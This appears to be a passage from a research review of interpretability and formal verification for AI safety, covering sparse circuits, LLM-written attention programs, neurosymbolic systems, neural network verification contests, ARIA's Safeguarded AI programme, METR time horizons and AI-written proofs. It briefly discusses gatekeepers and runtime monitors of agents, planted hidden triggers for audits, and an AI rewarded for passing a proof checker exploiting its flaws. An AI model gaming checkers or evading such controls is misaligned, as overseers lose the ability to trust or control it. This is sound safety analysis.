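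A different circuit provided a good test of faithfulness, because its explanation predicted an unexpected failure, which is harder than matching familiar answers. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If it worked this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tried this on the complete model, and it made the predicted mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

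A replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found serious problems with the method for isolating circuits. Its author used the method to look for a circuit that would perform a nonsensical task, following male names with "is" and female names with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

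In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". Every example used to isolate the circuit had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The complete model was right on 81% of the same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on that method.

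The replication's author concluded that the flaw lay in the method of isolating circuits rather than in sparse training. But the replication had also changed that method. Gao and colleagues replaced the removed parts with their average activity, while the replication set them to zero, and this change produced smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. A commenter suggested a stricter test in which an adversary switches removed parts back on in whatever combination does the most damage, since a faithful circuit should still work under those conditions.

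Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and hopes to extract sparse circuits from existing models instead. Just deleting weights from a finished model may not be enough. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tried this on an image model and found that the circuits behind its decisions were no smaller after adjusting for the total number of weights.

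Researchers continue to work on models trained to be sparse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in these models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people or specialised search methods had to propose the programs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used a language model instead. They showed it examples of how much weight an attention head assigns from each word in a sentence to the others, and asked for a Python function to reproduce these weights. An automated process ran each function on new sentences, showed the language model the function's best and worst results, and asked for one revision.

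If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ and $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the program's prediction, the score is

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

The team produced programs for all 1,664 heads in four models, the largest of which, Llama-3B, has about 3 billion parameters. The whole library cost about $150. Using the library's best program for each head gave Llama-3B an average score of 79%, which corresponds to roughly 88% of the weight in the right places. The score is lower because misplaced weight counts twice, so a program that puts 70% of the weight in the right places scores only 54%.

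The best test was to replace some of the models' attention heads with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. On multiple-choice questions, programs could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without making the models significantly worse.

Deleting the same heads did almost as little harm at first, which weakens the case that the programs explain a third of a language model. On the multiple-choice questions, replacement and deletion gave nearly the same results until they affected about half of GPT-2's heads, or a third of TinyLlama's. Many heads attend mainly to the first word and contribute little, so they are easy both to describe and to remove. The programs did better than deletion once the replacements reached heads that mattered more.

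The programs also describe only where an attention head attends. The neural network still computes what the head copies from there and everything outside the attention heads. For at least 95% of the heads in the two models where the team checked, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head, so a good match may reflect a generic attention pattern more than that head's specific function.

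Language models can therefore cheaply write candidate programs for models with billions of parameters, and computers can check those programs automatically. Nobody has shown that this method explains a whole language model of any size. Hayes and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no model's attention heads were fully characterised, and that a substantial fraction of the heads scored below 60%.

### Models that are symbolic from the start

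A typical neurosymbolic model uses a neural network to turn an image or text into symbols and an ordinary program to reason about them. To add five handwritten digits, for example, the network reads the digits and the program adds them. The program is a faithful explanation of the reasoning step because it is the code that carries out that step. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* goes further, with networks whose neurons can correspond exactly to logical formulas. When every neuron does, a person can read the formula directly from the network.

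Training usually provides only the final answer, so some errors in reading the symbols go uncorrected. If a network reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, for example, the sum is still 8. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares specially trained neurosymbolic systems with a simpler setup in which a general-purpose model such as Gemini reads the symbols without further training and passes them to the program.

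| Task | Lead of the specially trained systems, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | +11 |
| Evaluating handwritten arithmetic | +25 |
| Identifying plants from leaves | +31 |
| Working out family relationships from text | −39 |
| Answering questions about pictures of objects | −15 |

The trained systems won three of the five, but some of their lead came from right answers with wrong symbols. On the leaf task, Stein and colleagues found that when only the trained system was right, it had identified the leaf's features correctly in just 16% of cases. The gap also tended to narrow as the general-purpose models got larger, and the largest tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are far behind today's models.

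Even when special training loses to a general-purpose model, the system keeps its symbolic half, because the model's symbols still go to a program. Stein and colleagues want researchers to build on this arrangement. Its drawback for interpretability is that, although people can read the symbols and the program, the symbols now come from one of the largest and least understood networks in the world.

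### Which contests have symbolic methods entered?

Symbolic methods have their own benchmarks, mostly small ones. Four recent rule-extraction papers show that the work is still active but the results are hard to compare. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reached 90.8% agreement on the MAGIC telescope data with only six rules. *Bern2Edge* (2026) reports 91.8%, but with a network of a different design. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) compares its rules for a network with one hidden layer with ECLAIRE's for a network with three. *CORTEX* (2025) tested six methods on several datasets and judged them partly by how few rules they produced.

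The comparison in *NEUROLOGIC* also seems to contain an error. It lists the average length of ECLAIRE's rules on MAGIC as about 1,513 conditions, against 3.6 for its own. ECLAIRE's paper reports 396 rules with an average of 3.82 conditions each, or about 1,513 conditions in total. Geng and colleagues apparently compared ECLAIRE's total with their own average. Their method still needs far fewer rules, but the rules are about the same length.

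The best tests of faithfulness use networks whose program researchers already know. A compiler can turn a RASP program into a working transformer, so researchers can check an interpretability method's output against the original program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections of these programs, one of 121 and one of 86. Compiled networks don't look like trained ones, although researchers have developed ways to make their weights more like those of trained networks.

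Symbolic interpretability has hardly been tested on safety tasks, so it has not lost a fair contest there. None of the main studies described here tests a symbolic method on the tasks that mattered most for SAEs, such as detecting harmful intent or finding a hidden goal in an auditing game. The closest thing to a benchmark defeat is on ARC-AGI, where large models overtook hand-built program search, but that benchmark measures puzzle solving rather than the ability to explain networks.

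The record also doesn't show that researchers abandoned symbolic interpretability. Small groups kept publishing new methods throughout 2025 and 2026, though a few papers can't establish whether the work is growing. Its ideas also have a place in the wider field of mechanistic interpretability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) connects today's research on circuits with work from the 1990s that, much like MIPS, extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks.

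### Too hard to scale, or too little effort?

The case that symbolic methods can't scale is strong if the goal is to explain a whole language model. A model that can name the capitals of 200 countries must store 200 facts somewhere, and so must any program that reproduces its answers. Huang and colleagues think whole language models are unlikely to reduce to simple programs, because their training data are so varied. They hope instead to find small programs inside the models that handle particular tasks. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex things "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description", which would be a problem for all ambitious interpretability, not just the symbolic kind. It is difficult to keep the program short. Huang and colleagues' 16-million-line translation was nearly exact but too long for anyone to read.

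For parts of a model, the evidence fits the other explanation at least as well, that small teams have been competing with mature methods. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran ECLAIRE on a 2016 laptop and stopped any experiment after six hours. Hayes and colleagues spent $150 and allowed one revision per program, a tiny effort next to Google DeepMind's latest collection of SAEs. Neurosymbolic systems had to compete with general-purpose models that companies had spent huge sums to train. The average score for attention programs also rose with model size, from 69% for GPT-2 to 79% for Llama-3B. If there were a basic barrier, the score should have fallen, unless larger models simply have more heads that are easy to describe.

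More money would help to separate these explanations. Spending 100 times as much on attention programs would cost about $15,000. If the score on heads whose deletion harms the model barely improved after many rounds of revision by a stronger language model, the problem would probably be fundamental. A fair safety test of rule extraction would plant a rare trigger in a network, like the 50 dangerous inputs, and measure whether the rules revealed it more often than SAEs or ordinary testing did. ECLAIRE would probably fail, since it learns from the network's outputs on ordinary examples, which may never include the trigger. A method that reads programs from the weights would have a better chance, but first it would have to work on a network large enough to hide a trigger.

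## Did formal verification lose, and why is it attracting money again?

A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, so it can't miss a danger that is written into the specification, whereas a set of rules that agrees with a network on 99% of inputs can still miss every dangerous one. For decades, formal proof was too slow and expensive for most software. In November 2025, a British programme that had based a plan for safe AI on proof cancelled a large part of that plan. Less than a year later, AI systems were writing proofs about widely used software, and companies and funders were interested again.

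"Formal verification of AI" can mean proving something about a neural network, for example that no tiny change to a photograph will change the network's answer. It can also mean proving something about a network's output, usually a program. A proof about a program is valid no matter who or what wrote it, so nobody has to understand the network.

### How to prove something about a network

Take a network with one input $x$ and the output

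$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that $x$ can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and somebody wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.2.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates a range for each term and combines the ranges. The first term lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the output lies between $0.5-0.5=0$ and $1.5-0=1.5$. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The output can't reach the upper bound, because the first term is largest only when $x=1.5$ and the second is smallest only when $x$ is 1 or less.

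Splitting the input range at $x=1$ solves the problem, because the network is linear on each side. Below 1, the second term is zero and the output is $x$, which runs from 0.5 to 1. Above 1, the output is $x-(x-1)=1$. The true output range is therefore 0.5 to 1, and the claim holds.

Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative creates two cases, so $n$ of them can create $2^n$ cases. Twenty such units give about a million, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many combinations can't occur, but finding out which may take a long search.

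The best verifiers reduce the need for splitting by drawing straight lines above and below each ReLU. For $z$ between −0.5 and 0.5,

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \tfrac12 z+\tfrac14$$

for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. With $z=x-1$, the upper line shows that $f(x)\ge \tfrac12x+\tfrac14$, which is at least 0.5. The lower line with $\alpha=1$ shows that $f(x)\le 1$. These are the exact limits, and no splitting was necessary. In larger networks the lines usually leave some slack, so the verifier adjusts the slopes, then splits the units where that seems most useful and tries again.

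### The 2026 competition

Developers of neural network verification tools have held an annual contest since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a claim about the outputs and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving a true claim or finding an input that disproves a false one, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

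The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the linear bounds and splitting described above. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, by proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It drew on published techniques but beat tools that other groups had been improving for years.

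The 94% is less impressive than it looks, since entrants vote on which benchmarks go into the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered by one of the organisers, settled 46% of the problems by looking for a counterexample and trying linear bounds once, without splitting any problem into smaller ones. Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the contest.

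To catch such mistakes, one benchmark uses networks for which the organisers already know the correct verdict. They start with a 3-SAT formula, a logic puzzle about whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, and build a network that gives a particular output only if a solution exists. Any verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Better tools can still do well on the networks people care about, but they probably can't avoid the doubling in general.

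The networks in the contest range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. A typical aircraft collision-avoidance network has 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Small language models have billions of parameters, but size is only part of the difficulty, as the contest's one benchmark on sentences shows. Its networks sort sentences into two classes, and one network has to detect when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the lists. The verifier has to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

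That proof covers a network with about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produced the numbers. A new phrasing of the question might fall outside the box, and much of the box probably corresponds to no sentence at all. For a photograph, "no pixel changes by more than 1%" is at least a precise description of a small change, but nobody has an equally good description of sentences that mean the same thing.

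### Certified and tested robustness

An image classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no small change alters the label. Its empirical robustness is the share it still labels correctly under every attack tried so far. The empirical score is always at least as high, because it also counts any images that might be mislabeled once someone finds a better attack.

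Kaulen supplied the contest with six networks trained to be easy to certify, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on about 5% of the images. The certified and timed-out images together make up the share for which it found no successful attack, assuming that every other case ended in a counterexample or a wrong label. The permitted change to each pixel is a fraction of its full brightness range.

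| Images and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No successful attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
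| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 32.4% |

At 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network has the higher certified score, but the wide one resisted attack on more images. The wide network may be more robust and score worse only because it is harder to verify. A field that ranked networks by certified accuracy alone would favour networks that are easier to verify.

Certifiability also reduces accuracy. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks against a standard set of attacks, the best CIFAR-10 entries had passed 70% accuracy under attack at 8/255 by 2024, about twice the certified figures here. Those networks were much larger and trained on far more data, so the comparison is uneven. But a developer who wants a classifier that works well and resists known attacks has good reason to choose one without a proof.

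### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed a far more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a probability, for example

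$$P_M(\text{harm}\mid\text{the AI acts})-P_M(\text{harm}\mid\text{the AI does nothing})\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

where $M$ is the world model and $\varepsilon$ is the extra risk that people will accept. An AI system could propose a plan by any method, however opaque, and a "gatekeeper" would let it act only if the proof passed.

Small versions of this exist. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers nine control tasks, each with equations for how the system moves. The tool has to prove that every state in a certain set is safe and that no single step takes the system out of the set. If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe indefinitely. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe each system's whole state.

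### Can anyone specify harm?

The main objection is that a proof concerns a mathematical model, and nobody can write down a model of the physical world, or a definition of harm, that is good enough for a powerful AI system. Andrew Dickson made a version of this argument in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof might show, for example, that a controller keeps the pressure in a tank below a limit, assuming that a valve closes within two seconds. If the valve sticks, the tank may burst even though the proof is correct.

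Supporters can reply that the first uses would be narrow. Engineers already agree on safe limits for the voltage in a power grid or the dose from a medical pump, so work can begin without a general definition of harm. This is a good answer for machines with well-understood physics, but it helps little with a general assistant, which might cause harm by persuading someone or by helping to design a weapon.

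A second reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. ARIA, the British agency that funded Dalrymple's programme, wants models that allow for unknown probabilities, and monitors that check whether observations still fit the model. ARIA also describes combining a main controller with a backup. These measures would help with the stuck valve, but they can't make the guarantee more reliable than the model. If a proof limits the risk to one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, the proof can't justify much more confidence than 99%.

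People also disagree about which risks are acceptable. ARIA funded six teams to work on this, with projects on AI that follows the law, combining people's safety preferences, and public deliberation about specifications. Their work might make a specification more legitimate, but it would not make it more complete.

Other safety methods also depend on somebody's idea of harm, and a specification at least puts that idea in writing, where critics can examine it. But a fixed specification covers only the harms people foresaw when they wrote it, while a person reviewing an AI system's behaviour may recognise others.

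Writing a correct specification is still difficult when a language model does it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when models translate ordinary language into formal statements, the results are usually grammatical but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on a bad translation gives false assurance. The survey rates runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as it works, as the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one study, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably result in the agent completing its task safely.

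### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme was the largest test the guaranteed-safe approach was likely to get in Britain. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan had strands for mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications such as energy grids and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that showing AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

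ARIA cancelled the £18m machine learning strand (see the first section) after very little deliberation. Dalrymple told ARIA's interviewer he had mentioned to colleagues that the programme would more likely than not reject every bidder. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed. The money went to the tools strand.

General-purpose models could replace the capabilities the strand was supposed to develop, but not the strong governance and security standards ARIA had required of whoever got the money. Using commercial models means relying on companies ARIA doesn't control. ARIA's May 2026 thesis lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

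ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, though it let the existing projects finish. Researchers on one project had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes the interviewees described. ARIA had originally assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which would have left room for a safer way to deploy it. It wrote that rapid progress had falsified this hypothesis.

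By May 2026 Nora Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he had become a technical adviser. In its new thesis, the programme said that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so it would try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its current call funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break what they build.

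ARIA's case for formal verification rests partly on HACMS, an earlier American programme run by DARPA that put verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, into real vehicles. According to ARIA, these components withstood sustained attack by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carries people. ARIA had no comparable success to cite for AI systems acting in the physical world.

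### Were the models improving faster than expected?

Dalrymple supported the decision with measurements from METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers estimate how long each of more than 100 software tasks takes a human expert, then fit a curve to a model's successes and failures. In its usual form the curve is

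$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is $h$, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. It measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

Whether 2025's models beat expectations depends on whose expectations we use. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called it "on-trend". But ARIA designed its programme in early 2024, a year before METR published a trend. METR (2026) revised its tasks, but the choice of period mattered more than the revision.

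| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

About 22 months passed between ARIA's original thesis and the cancellation. In that time, horizons would grow about elevenfold if they doubled every 196 days, and more than 180-fold if they doubled every 89 days. Someone who had planned around the slower rate would have had good reason to reconsider.

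The exact horizons are much less certain than the direction of the trend. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a plausible error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

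Later results supported ARIA's judgement. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

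METR's tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, so they are a reasonable guide to progress in writing proofs but a poor one to progress in deciding what to prove. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

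### Proofs written by AI

Verification used to be expensive mainly because people had to write the proofs. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of code. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts its proof at 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day per line of kernel code.

Language models suit formal verification unusually well. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq checks each step with a small trusted program, so a model can guess, fail and try again. Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker will reject it. Proofs are also convenient for training because a computer can score them.

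Progress was fast. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge et al.) tested whether models of the GPT-4 generation could add the annotations that a verifier needs to more than 750 programs, and the best model succeeded on 68%. In February 2026, Stérin's *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in an existing computer-checked proof, with no help beyond the prompt. Proofs of those lemmas were already public, so the model may have seen some in training. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days that September to write the theorem's first complete computer-checked proof, which ran to 13 million lines.

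The largest result for software came in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs for bugs by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such testing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a sense of the scale.

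EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. This is a narrower guarantee than saying that the 123 libraries are secure. An image library could meet it and still decode every picture wrongly. The proofs also don't cover x86 processors, which most servers and PCs use and which are harder to model. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux.

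Small teams can now attempt much larger projects too. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a system that its author, a formal methods specialist, built and verified in five weeks, from the application down to the chip design, using AI agents on consumer subscriptions. The paper doesn't claim that others could do the same.

### What a checked proof can miss

A machine-checked proof is only as reliable as its checker, which can have bugs. Days after the Fermat announcement, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a flaw in Lean let it accept a very short bogus proof of the same theorem. Lean's developers have fixed the flaw, and it gives no particular reason to doubt the long proof. But an AI system rewarded for passing the checker might find such a flaw before people do.

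Verified code also runs on software that nobody has verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run.

Errors in the specification are the hardest to catch, because the checker has nothing to compare the specification with. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes a formal specification of a new encryption standard that computed a different function from the standard. A complete proof would have shown only that the code matched the wrong function. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the specification's writers, so this is one side's account, but it gives the exact file and the date of the change.

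In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the hard part. Their company sells expertise in both, but ARIA came to the same conclusion and now funds tools that help people look for hidden assumptions in specifications.

### Why the money came back

Formal verification was too expensive for nearly everyone, but it never lost a decisive contest against software testing. AI has since removed much of the cost. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) adds that AI has increased demand, because programmers often don't understand the code their agents write. AI has also made attacks cheaper. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification ninth in importance on its agenda, partly because AI agents might exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on.

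*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that the number of verification start-ups has "skyrocketed". There is no good estimate of their total investment. Most are selling more reliable software, not a solution to alignment. Verified software could still help contain an AI system that people don't trust, because the proof doesn't depend on the system's intentions. It would not stop the system from misusing access that people had deliberately given it.

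AI progress has therefore revived work on proving ordinary software correct. Nobody has yet shown that a pound spent on such proofs prevents more break-ins than a pound spent on testing, though ARIA's attack teams may provide some evidence. Researchers who verify neural networks had never stopped improving their tools, but they remain far from proving anything important about a large language model.

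ARIA's decision to cancel the machine learning strand looks justified, even given only what it knew in 2025. General models were improving quickly, the agency kept the money, and it could have restarted the work later. The case for dropping gatekeepers was political, so it isn't evidence about whether they would work. ARIA concluded that governments were unlikely to agree on them in time.

No one has fairly tested the claim that a world model and a specification can keep a capable AI system safe in the physical world. In one possible test, engineers would write the model and specification for a single system, such as a water-treatment plant, before an AI system takes control of it in a realistic simulation. An independent team would then look for harmful actions that the safety proof allows. A second group, with the same budget, would protect the plant by conventional means to provide a baseline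 that the proof would have to beat.
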